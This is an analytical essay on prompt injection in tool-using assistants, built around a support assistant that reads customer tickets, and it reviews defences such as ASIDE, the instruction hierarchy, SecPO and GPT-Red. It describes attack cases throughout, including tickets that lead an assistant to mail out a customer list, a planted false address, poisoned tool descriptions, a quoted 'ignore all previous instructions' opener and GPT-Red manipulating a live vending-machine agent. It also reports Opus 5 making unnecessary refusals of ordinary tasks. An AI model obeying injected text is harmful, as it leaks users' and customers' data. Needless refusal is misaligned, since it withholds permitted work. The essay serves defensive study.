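This test measures only attribution, because the remark contains no instruction to follow. It still matters for the support assistant, because the tutorial's host joins a server's text blocks into one string. If the ticket server adds a line after the customer's words, the model has to work out for itself where the customer's words end. The zero error rates are encouraging, but they come from remarks that weren't meant to confuse the model. A customer who wanted to confuse it would write something that matched the surrounding text. When there were no markers, remarks that suited the pasted text, such as a code comment after code, raised the same three models' error rates to between 56% and 65.3%.

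### Why SQL injection had a cure

SQL injection, the older attack that gave prompt injection its name, does have a cure. A vulnerable program pastes a visitor's text between the quotation marks of a command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Dana'
```

A quotation mark in that text can end the name early, and the database then treats the rest as part of the command. The cure is a parameterised query, which leaves a gap for the text:

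```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

In a parameterized query, the database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the supplied text. It then only compares that text with the names in the table, so a quotation mark is just an odd character in a name. This holds for every possible string, so nobody has to collect hostile strings or measure how often they work.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that prompt injection has no cure equivalent to the one for SQL injection and may well never have a complete fix. Its author, David C, is the centre's technical director for platforms research. In a database, instructions are things the engine does and data are things it stores or uses. A model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token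 from the text so far. Training a model to prefer instructions, or highlighting the data for it, imposes a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. The post therefore recommends that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what it can do when confused. It adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a model.

The practical advice seems right, but next-token prediction is a weak argument for it. Predicting tokens describes a model's output, so a designer could still supply data through a separately marked input. A better reason is that a database can compare a value like "Dana" with other strings without interpreting it, while an assistant that summarises a ticket has to process what the ticket means. The designer has to let that meaning influence the summary and somehow keep it from influencing the choice of tools.

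The tool call is already parameterised, with separate fields for the recipient and the body. The attack succeeds one step earlier, when the model generates the values for those fields.

### Marking data inside the model

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) gives models something closer to a parameterised query. A language model first uses a lookup table to convert each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Normally "send" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a ticket, and the model's later layers must distinguish the two from context. With ASIDE, the application flags every token as 0 for instructions or 1 for data. The model's code then rotates each data token's embedding by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning (a, b) into (−b, a). This preserves the embedding's internal structure but makes it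 recognisably different from the instruction version.

The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters to the model. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions with inputs, none of which contained an attack, to teach it what the two forms meant. They compared the result with the same models fine-tuned in the usual way, which marks the data with special tokens and a written explanation.

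Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the separation score rose by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points. Utility mostly held up, but Mistral 7B, which had the largest gain in separation, dropped from 45.0% to 25.3% on the SEP measure of utility. The average success rate of simple injection attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% in one test with attacks in ordinary text and from 45.6% to 28.1% in another. These reductions were uneven, and on a harder version of the second test, the success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

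The rotation itself seems to cause the improvement. When the researchers gave the probe's tokens their unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else, the model carried out the probe almost twice as often.

ASIDE weakens the claim that a model cannot have a built-in distinction between instructions and data. In the model the researchers examined most closely, a simple classifier could tell the two apart with 100% accuracy from the first layer. Yet a model can still act on the data when information about each token's role is available at the input. ASIDE's version of Qwen 2.5 had a separation score of 64.1%, so it still carried out more than a third of the probes it could answer.

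### A marker nobody can forge and a marker the model is bound to respect

Discussions of role markers often run together two properties that need different kinds of evidence.

A marker is unforgeable if a server can't send text that ends up with a different marker. Ordinary code can guarantee this. The provider's software can encode a server's text so that no sequence of characters in it produces a role marker. With ASIDE, the application sets the flag, so an email can't remove its own flag. Programmers can check such code like any other, and it works the same way on every input.

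A marker that labels text as instructions or data is binding if the model's actions depend on it as the rules require, whatever the text contains. Database code enforces this distinction in a parameterised query, but a language model has only a trained tendency to follow it. The separation score measures that tendency on a sample.

The tendency can be weak even when the markers are genuine. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of models that had read identical web text under different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When applied to text written in the style of a user but marked as tool output, the classifiers mostly classified it as user text. Style apparently affected the models' internal representation of role more than the marker did. For the support assistant,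 this means that a customer could gain a user's influence by writing like a user, even if the host labeled every ticket correctly.

A vendor who says that attackers can't spoof its role markers may be telling the truth, and has answered only half the question.

### A proof that separation is impossible?

No marker has yet proved binding, and a binding one may be impossible. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, June 2026) presents a theorem that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in ordinary models.

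Their argument begins with a limit on recovering the source of a text. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token, and has to guess whether the token came from a trusted or an untrusted source. Both are equally likely beforehand. The best possible observer is then wrong with probability

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

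For example, a representation might have only two possible values, "sounds like an order" and "doesn't". If trusted text sounds like an order 90% of the time and untrusted text 20% of the time, the total variation distance is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the lowest possible error is ½ × (1 − 0.7), or 15%. An observer who calls everything that sounds like an order trusted will reach this minimum, misjudging 10% of the trusted text and 20% of the untrusted text, for an average of 15%. If an attacker makes untrusted text sound like an order 90% of the time as well, the distance falls to zero and the observer can do no better than chance.

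The second step is that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that produces the model's decisions about refusals, tools and stored memories. The third is that a text can be reworded or encoded in endlessly many ways, while training covers finitely many. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee what they call Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires those decisions to be the same for any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing.

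The theorem does not apply to systems that enforce separation by construction. Some of these process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, or block untrusted text from reaching the trusted computation. Others leave tool authorisation to a policy engine outside the model. A policy engine that approves any mail the user could send formally qualifies for this exemption, but in practice the model still picks the recipient.

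#### Whether the assumption contains the conclusion

The argument by Pant and colleagues that a model can't separate trusted from untrusted text without error largely assumes its conclusion. The raw embeddings of single tokens certainly overlap, because an ordinary model gives "send" the same embedding wherever it comes from. But a model chooses its tool calls using the representations in its later layers, which depend on all the preceding text. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions of these representations for trusted and untrusted text also overlap. Their formula then gives an error above zero because the error is zero only when the distributions don't overlap.

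In support, they compared system prompts with users' chat messages in Llama 3.1 8B using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which was 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. They take this to show substantial overlap throughout. The statistic can't show overlap, because two sets of points that don't overlap can still have a small discrepancy if they lie close together. System prompts and chat messages also differ in subject and style, so the measurement doesn't separate the effect of source from that of content.

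The architecture doesn't force an overlap either. If untrusted text can never produce a role marker, a short program could recover the source of every token by tracking the last marker. The theorem doesn't prevent a model's later layers from computing the same thing. In the ASIDE study, classifiers separated instructions from data fairly reliably in ordinary models after several layers. Work by Ye and colleagues suggests that attackers can exploit style to blur the difference. That is a much better reason to worry, but it is an experimental finding about particular models.

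The last step of the proof is also invalid. Training on finitely many wordings can't guarantee the right decision on a wording outside that set, but the proof's conclusion that the decision on such a wording is wrong doesn't follow from this. A program that has passed a thousand tests of addition may well add every pair of numbers correctly, even though the tests don't prove that it does.

A weaker claim holds without any theorem about embeddings, which is that nobody can certify a model's behaviour on all inputs by training and testing it on some. This is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace Anderson's reference monitor with a model. His third requirement was that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely, so a model would fail it even if it behaved perfectly, because nobody could show that it did.

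#### Whether a protocol needs this property

More fundamentally, a model can satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control perfectly and still obey unauthorized requests. For example, a model might mail the customer list to the outside address whenever a ticket asks for it, whether the request is in plain English, in French or in an encoded form. This satisfies the property because the model's decisions depend only on what the ticket means. The definition explicitly allows the meaning of untrusted text to affect these decisions, so that a model can refuse harmful requests. But the ticket in the running example is a plainly worded request from somebody without the authority to make it.

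The property isn't necessary for safety either, although its inventors call it minimal. Suppose a customer asks for a corrected invoice and the assistant sends one. Another customer makes the same request in base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and the assistant asks a colleague to review it. The two requests mean the same thing but lead to different actions, so the assistant violates the property, even though most companies would be pleased with how it behaved.

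An agent protocol needs to ensure that untrusted text influences an action only as far as someone with the authority to permit that action has allowed. A model can behave the same way however text is encoded and still not meet this requirement.

Pant and colleagues are similarly loose about ASIDE, which they cite as an early example of the separation that escapes their theorem. But ASIDE only marks the tokens at the input. Data tokens then pass through the same layers as instructions and influence the same outputs, which is the situation the theorem describes. An attacker can't forge the marker, but ASIDE's own results show that it doesn't force the model to treat the marked tokens as data.

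### A narrower result about input filters

Instead of changing the model, a host could filter the text before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, April 2026) treats such a filter as a function that rewrites each input. The paper scores every input by how badly the model would behave in response, and calls an input safe if its score is below a threshold. It proves that no filter can be continuous (giving similar inputs similar rewrites), leave safe inputs unchanged, and make every input safe all at once.

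A toy case shows why. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter has to leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If it is continuous, it can't suddenly send 0.5 somewhere else, so it also leaves 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 isn't below the threshold. With further assumptions about how steeply the score rises near the threshold, a whole region of clearly unsafe inputs also gets through. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

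The theorem applies only to continuous filters, which excludes a filter that replaces any suspicious ticket with a fixed notice. In the toy case, sending every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 works perfectly. Bhatt and colleagues state this limit explicitly, and also exclude changes to the model's training or architecture, filters on its output, and human review. They add that the first result is harmless if the model's behaviour exactly at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

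The trilemma also has a proven version for finite sets of inputs, which fits text better because text is discrete. In that version, a filter that leaves safe inputs unchanged and makes every output safe must turn some different inputs into the same output. This loses information, but a company may not mind if ten hostile tickets all become the same notice. The trilemma thus rules out a filter that smoothly rewrites every ticket into a safe version of itself. It doesn't explain the harder problem for a real filter, which is recognising the hostile ticket.

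### "Do what this ticket asks"

Users often want agents to obey text in the data position, which this section has so far counted as a failure. A developer tells a coding agent to fix the bug described in an issue, or a support worker tells an assistant to carry out the request in a ticket. A model that treated tickets only as material to summarize would be useless for this, but a model that carried out the request correctly would lose points on the SEP test. ASIDE avoids the problem by assuming that the application fixes each text's role in advance, as in an email program that always treats emails as data. It leaves assistants that have to work out the roles during a task to future research.

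One can reply that separation, properly understood, still holds here. The instruction comes from the user and the ticket supplies its content, just as a database can store a command as text until a program runs it. If the user had asked only for a summary, the same sentence in the ticket would have had no effect.

That reply seems correct, and it keeps separation useful as a default. An assistant that summarises tickets never needs to follow instructions in them, and a model with good separation will make fewer mistakes. But the reply also shows that separation does little to determine which requests the model should follow once the user has delegated something. Suppose the user says to do what a ticket asks, and the ticket asks for both a corrected invoice and the customer list. Both requests are in the data position, and only the customer's entitlement distinguishes them, which neither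 a role marker nor a rotated embedding encodes.

The problem is worse for text the model is meant to follow, such as a server's usage instructions. Han's compatibility note was in the instruction position, where separating instructions from data gives no protection.

The objection is therefore valid against strict separation as a rule for every agent. It doesn't support leaving the boundary to the model, because a user who delegates to a ticket gives the model a harder decision than the one the separation score tests. David C reports a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that had read a customer's ticket could then request that customer's own invoice but could not open the customer list, however the ticket was worded. Taken literally, the rule would also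 stop the assistant from mailing Dana after it had read the tickets, since no customer may send mail from the user's account. To allow that message, the host would need a record, made before the model read any ticket, that the user had asked for it.

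## Training models to rank the sources of instructions

A developer can train an assistant's model to give each source of text only the weight it deserves, rather than take privileges away from the assistant after it reads a ticket. If the training works well enough, even the tutorial's host is safe without changes to it or to the protocol. Results improved a great deal during 2026 and are the best evidence for relying on the model as the trust boundary.

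### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to operating systems. An operating system runs its own core in kernel mode, with access to everything, and gives users' programs much less access. The language models of the time behaved like a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, so a stranger's text could reach the user's private data and functions. The paper proposes ranking the sources of instructions. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more privileged source.

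The first version of the instruction hierarchy had three levels. Its developers trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts between those levels, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. This newer paper uses five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily. It also borrows the "no write up" rule from computer security, which here means that a tool's output can't override the platform's safety rules.

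OpenAI still ranks instructions by source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking with the system message at the top, followed by the developer, the user and then tool responses. Everything the ticket server returns therefore ranks below everything the user says.

This ranking doesn't obviously settle the running example, because it resolves conflicts and the customer's request doesn't contradict anything the user said. A model could send both the email to Dana and the one requested in the ticket without disobeying anyone. Wallace and colleagues define prompt injection as untrusted instructions that conflict with the developer's or user's *intent*, which covers the extra email. But then the model has to work out what the user would have wanted, which again requires it to judge authority.

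Models also learn to rank sources without deliberate training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much of their training data consists of logged conversations in which the replies almost always follow the system prompt. A model therefore gives more weight to system and user text than to tool output, even without instructions from the host to do so. This training also makes a wrong label more harmful, because the model is more likely to follow whatever appears under a privileged marker.

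### From StruQ to SecPO

Academic researchers have mostly used just two ranks, trusted and untrusted. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest in a line of defences that take this approach. The first, StruQ, gave untrusted data its own message type, so a host sends the user's request in one type of message and the ticket in another. Library code prevents untrusted text from forging the message type, but the model must still be trained not to follow instructions in messages marked as data.

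Meta-SecAlign, a later defence in the same line, does this with planted instructions. The researchers take an ordinary exercise, consisting of an instruction and some data, and insert the instruction from another exercise at the beginning or end of the data. The undefended model supplies both a good and a bad answer for each example, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The good answer is its response to the original exercise, without the planted text, and the bad answer is its response to the planted instruction.

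Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for making a model prefer one answer to another. For any input *x*, the model's preference for the good answer is

S(x) = log P(good | x) − log P(bad | x)

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Write S₀ for the same quantity in the undefended model, which stays fixed. DPO adjusts the new model to minimise

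DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ S(attacked) − S₀(attacked) ] )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1 in these experiments, controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the undefended one. The loss is small once the new model's preference for the good answer exceeds the undefended model's by a comfortable margin on the same attacked input. Further training then hardly changes the new model.

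The anchor exists to stop a model from losing its general abilities while it learns a new preference. For prompt injection it is a strange choice, because the undefended model's behaviour on attacked inputs is exactly what the defender wants to get rid of. Chen and colleagues asked what an ideal anchor would look like. It would respond to an attacked input as if the attack weren't there, and to a clean input just as the undefended model does. No such model exists, but the researchers planted the attacks themselves, so they can find out how it would respond by giving the undefended model the clean input. That is the whole change:

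SecPO loss = −log σ( β × [ S(attacked) − S₀(clean) ] )

Suppose the undefended model's preference for the good answer is −20 on an attacked ticket and 300 on the clean one, and training has raised the new model's preference on the attacked ticket to 30. With DPO, the bracket is 30 − (−20) = 50, which β scales to 5, so the loss is about 0.007 and training has almost stopped. With SecPO, the bracket is 30 − 300 = −270, which β scales to −27, so the loss is about 27 and training continues at full strength.

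For any single example, the two losses push the model's weights in the same direction, but SecPO pushes harder on the examples where the planted text had most influenced the undefended model. In one training run, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the bad answers to about −400 and SecPO to about −700. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, minimising their loss is equivalent to rewarding secure answers while keeping the model close to the ideal anchor. They don't show that their training data meet those conditions, so the support for SecPO comes from experiments.

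SecPO's second change is to the planted instructions, which came from a fixed template in Meta-SecAlign. In SecPO, an attacking model writes eight versions for each example, the model in training responds to all of them, and a judging model scores how far each response followed the attack. The highest-scoring version is the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the highest-scoring attack overall. This process, called adversarial training, took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers reused the winning attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 7 hours on eight chips.

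### What an adaptive attacker changes

A defence that does very well against a fixed list of attacks can still do badly against an attacker who revises failed attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, used such adaptive attacks to get past published defences against prompt injection. In the version that Chen and colleagues reproduced, a language model writes candidate attacks, the defended system responds, and the search keeps and recombines the most promising ones, for up to 800 attempts per case.

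Meta-SecAlign had reported single-digit success rates for attackers. The table shows attackers' success rates against Qwen3.6-27B, as percentages, without a defence and with each kind of training.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, adaptive, up to 800 attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
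| SEP, adaptive, up to 800 attempts | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

AgentDojo is close to the running example. An agent with tools carries out a user's task, an attacker plants text in its data to get it to call a tool, and the attack succeeds if the agent makes the call. Meta-SecAlign looks like a near-complete solution to the benchmark's fixed attack, but against the adaptive attack it is barely better than no defence at all. Its training seems to have taught the model to resist attacks like those it had seen.

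SecPO with adversarial training holds up much better, with attacks succeeding in 7 of 80 cases (8.8%). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 17%, but even 17% is far below 78.8%. The attacker was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same settings as in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and one of that paper's authors confirmed the reproduction. The average cost of a successful attack also rose from $5.92 to $34.90.

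In all the AgentDojo tests, the host also used a simple defence that repeats the user's request to the model. All three versions of the model had this defence, so the comparison between them is fair, but the 8.8% rate is for the model and the defence together.

Both of SecPO's changes contributed. On the adaptive SEP test, adversarial training with the old loss brought Qwen's rate down from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss brought it down to 13.3%.

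The defence also worked in situations outside its training. The training examples were simple exercises with no tools, yet the model resisted attacks in multi-step agent tasks. The test attacks came from different search methods, including an attacking model that the researchers trained separately against each defended model. With ten attempts, that attacker succeeded in 1.8% of cases against this model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The defended model had trained only on text, but it also resisted instructions written into images, where no attack succeeded in up to 1,600 attempts per case. It completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, about as many as the undefended model, so its resistance to attacks didn't come from refusing tasks in general.

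Chen and colleagues conclude that a model alone can be very robust, which weakens the common claim that nobody can rely on a model for security. The experiments at least show that training can teach a model more than how to recognise old attacks.

The researchers also write that prompt injection isn't solved, and they recommend combining robust models with detectors and sandboxes. Even if training works, a rate like 8.8% may not be low enough for a security boundary.

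### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied the same principle on a far larger scale. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker for testing its browser agent. GPT-Red, which the company announced in July 2026, is a more powerful successor that it keeps for internal use. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. Each round of training goes roughly as follows:

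1. The training program picks a task, a defending model and a place for the attack, usually one tool response. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, observes the responses and revises. It then submits one final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
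4. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.

Both models improve, so each faces a harder opponent as training goes on. In one experiment, an attacker model without any special training also succeeded more often when it could revise its attacks based on earlier attempts than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

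OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) compares the system of that name with human attackers on scenarios from a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the competition with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Anyone who tested GPT-5.1 only with human attackers would have badly underestimated its vulnerability. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the live agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

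OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol fails against GPT-Red's direct injections 0.05% of the time, and OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary abilities.

The 0.05% success rate is for direct injection, in which the user types into the chat to override the system's or developer's rules, so it is less relevant to agent protocols than it looks. A hostile ticket is an indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, from OpenAI's own tests. The direct figure also comes from tests with GPT-Red, the same attacker that supplied the training attacks.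 The test environments were new to GPT-5.6, but an attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

### Rates for Claude models

Anthropic's published rates vary so much with the test that a single figure for a model means little. The company's cards and posts distinguish the model from its safeguards, which are extra defences outside it, such as programs that scan for attacks.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
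|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, Anthropic's own attacker | Average per attempt | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6%, or 57.1% at 200 with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
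| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the second from Anthropic. The technology news site VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's system card, the developer's published report on its abilities and risks, and later did the same for Opus 4.8's coding results. The last two rows come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

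Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but failed to resist most attacks in a graphical interface, where it works by looking at a screen and clicking. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6 in the coding environment, more likely because the test was harder than because the model was weaker. Only the last two rows of the table used the same test, so the other rows shouldn't be read as a record of progress.

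Those two rows show a real improvement. The attack success rate at 15 attempts fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes because Claude models had scored nearly perfectly on its predecessor. The new benchmark's 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

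Still, the benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks, and Meta-SecAlign's results show that a good score on such a collection can mean little. Opus 5 may well do much better than Meta-SecAlign against an adaptive attacker, but the 2.0% figure doesn't establish that. Gray Swan plans to add new scenarios to its tests every quarter, which would help.

In a separate test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The test used Anthropic's own software, whose safeguards may have stopped some attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone. A company that uses Anthropic's browser product gets those safeguards too, but a developer who connects the same model to a host like the tutorial's does not.

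Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, calls Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Some of that resistance may make the model less useful. Chen and colleagues gave Opus 5 the 60 ordinary tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark where an agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads. It completed 70.0% of them, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and unnecessary refusals explained much of the difference. Google and OpenAI report further progress against prompt injection in their October 2026 launch posts for two newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Terra.

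### Which requests the training covers

Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still worked on their best model. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. The agent did so, but also followed an unrelated instruction in a project's README file to write new code with a weak security function. Among the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, a collection of realistic agent tasks, the agent also completed the user's task in 75. These attacks exploit the gap in the instruction hierarchy, since the two requests don't conflict. Attackers can also leave out the instruction and supply false information that leads the agent to take the harmful action.

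The training also depends on the host labelling text correctly. In the SecPO experiments, all text an attacker could write arrived in the message type for untrusted data, and the researchers exclude cases where the model must decide for itself what to trust. GPT-Red's attacks arrive in tool responses and unprivileged files. Neither set-up covers text the model is meant to follow, such as the tool descriptions and usage instructions that carried Han's compatibility note.

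Chen and colleagues distinguish three things a model could learn to do with an instruction in a ticket, even with perfect labels: disregard it entirely, process it as information without obeying it, or follow it only where it is consistent with what the user asked for. SecPO trains for the first, which would stop the email with the customer list. But a support assistant also needs the second, because Dana's summary should include a customer's request for a corrected invoice. If the user tells the assistant to do what the ticket asks, it needs the third, which Chen and colleagues describe as an open problem. They warn that a request can be relevant to the user's task without the user having authorised it.

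## Relying on the model to refuse bad requests

A model that mistakes a customer's words in a ticket for the user's can still prevent the harm by refusing to email the customer list to a stranger. But a model can also attribute every sentence in the ticket correctly and fail to recognize that the email is harmful, because harm often depends on facts outside the context window, such as who owns an address or what the company has agreed with a supplier.

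### Three versions of the ticket

If the customer openly asks for the full customer list and says not to tell the support staff, a current model has a good chance of refusing, because the bulk export of personal data and the request for secrecy are both explicit in the text.

Now suppose the ticket's author claims to be the company's outside auditor, mentions a quarterly reconciliation and asks for the list by Friday. The tool call and the damage are the same as before. But companies do send customer lists to auditors, and the model can't verify from the ticket that the author is the company's auditor. Refusing may block a legitimate request. Asking the user is probably the best response, but then the user has to recognise the attack. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), a journal article on attacks through tool descriptions,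 warns that attackers often present harmful actions as research, system testing or work in an isolated environment, and that this makes models more likely to comply.

The third ticket contains no request, only a passing remark that Dana has moved to another office, that her old mailbox no longer works, and that she now reads mail at a new address, which belongs to the attacker. The user has asked the assistant to mail the summary to Dana, so the model sends it to the new address. The model had no bad request to refuse, because the user did want the summary mailed to Dana. Separating instructions from data doesn't help either, because the model treated the ticket as data and still used the false address in it. The system lacked a check on whether a customer is a reliable source for a colleague's address. The host could have looked Dana up in the company directory.

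OpenAI described the same difficulty in March 2026 with filters that try to catch malicious text before an agent reads it. Against well-developed attacks, filtering becomes as hard as "detecting a lie or misinformation, and often without necessary context". The model usually lacks that context too.

Test results can therefore depend heavily on the kind of attack. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 0.00% success rate in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), by Johann Rehberger, who publishes as wunderwuzzi, reported a success rate of 60 to 80% on a small sample against the same model in the same mode. The commissioned testers had optimised their attacks against an older model, whereas Rehberger targeted Opus 5. He also stresses that an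 attack need not tell the model what to do. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed.

### How seldom models refused poisoned tools

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of this kind on real MCP servers. It used 1,348 test cases across 45 servers with 353 tools. Each case added one poisoned tool, whose description contained a harmful instruction and a reason for following it. One instruction was to send all email to a proxy address for "secure routing". The user then made an ordinary request. An attack succeeded only if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to do the harm, so the poisoned tool never had to run.

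Across 20 combinations of model and setting, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average, and in 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. These models are long out of date and the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but Wang and colleagues' explanation is still useful. Safety training had taught the models to recognise harmful content, but the attacks used trusted tools for normally legitimate actions, such as reading a file or sending an email, which were wrong only because nobody had authorised them.

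A low refusal rate is not necessarily bad. Most of the failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned description and continued with the user's task, which is better for the user than a refusal. But some models probably ignored the description because they weren't capable enough to connect the planted rule with the user's request. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded only 14.9% of the time, well below the rate for stronger models, and turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack only because it is less stealthy.

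The most effective attacks kept the tool call the user intended but changed one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for the two kinds that made the model call a different tool. The third ticket is a similar case, in which the assistant sends the right email to the wrong address.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results also suggest that it was reacting to how the text looked rather than spotting attacks in general. The success rate of the argument-changing attacks fell from 47.7% to 6.4% when the attackers put a conspicuous tag marked "important" in front of their text. It rose to 53.7% when they instead opened with a command to ignore all previous instructions, which is at least as suspicious.

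### One model in seven hosts

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven hosts, which it calls clients. The journal version dates the tests to November 2025. All the hosts except Gemini CLI ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers connected each host to a malicious server whose tool descriptions were designed to make the model read files containing credentials, log the user's activity, display a link with a disguised destination, or download and run a script. "Partial" means that the attack went ahead with warnings or limitations.

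| Host | Read secret files | Log tool use | Disguised link | Run remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

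In the two most dangerous tests, most of the protection came from the model's refusals. They stopped the file-reading attack in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, and the remote script in Claude Desktop, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code.

The link test was the main one in which the host's own code clearly affected the result. Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a terminal, where they couldn't produce the clickable link, so the attack failed whatever the model wrote. Continue displayed the link but showed the real address when the user hovered over it. Cursor and Cline rejected scripts from suspicious domains such as attacker.com, but an attacker can get around this by registering a domain with a harmless name. Five of the seven hosts did not automatically check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partially.

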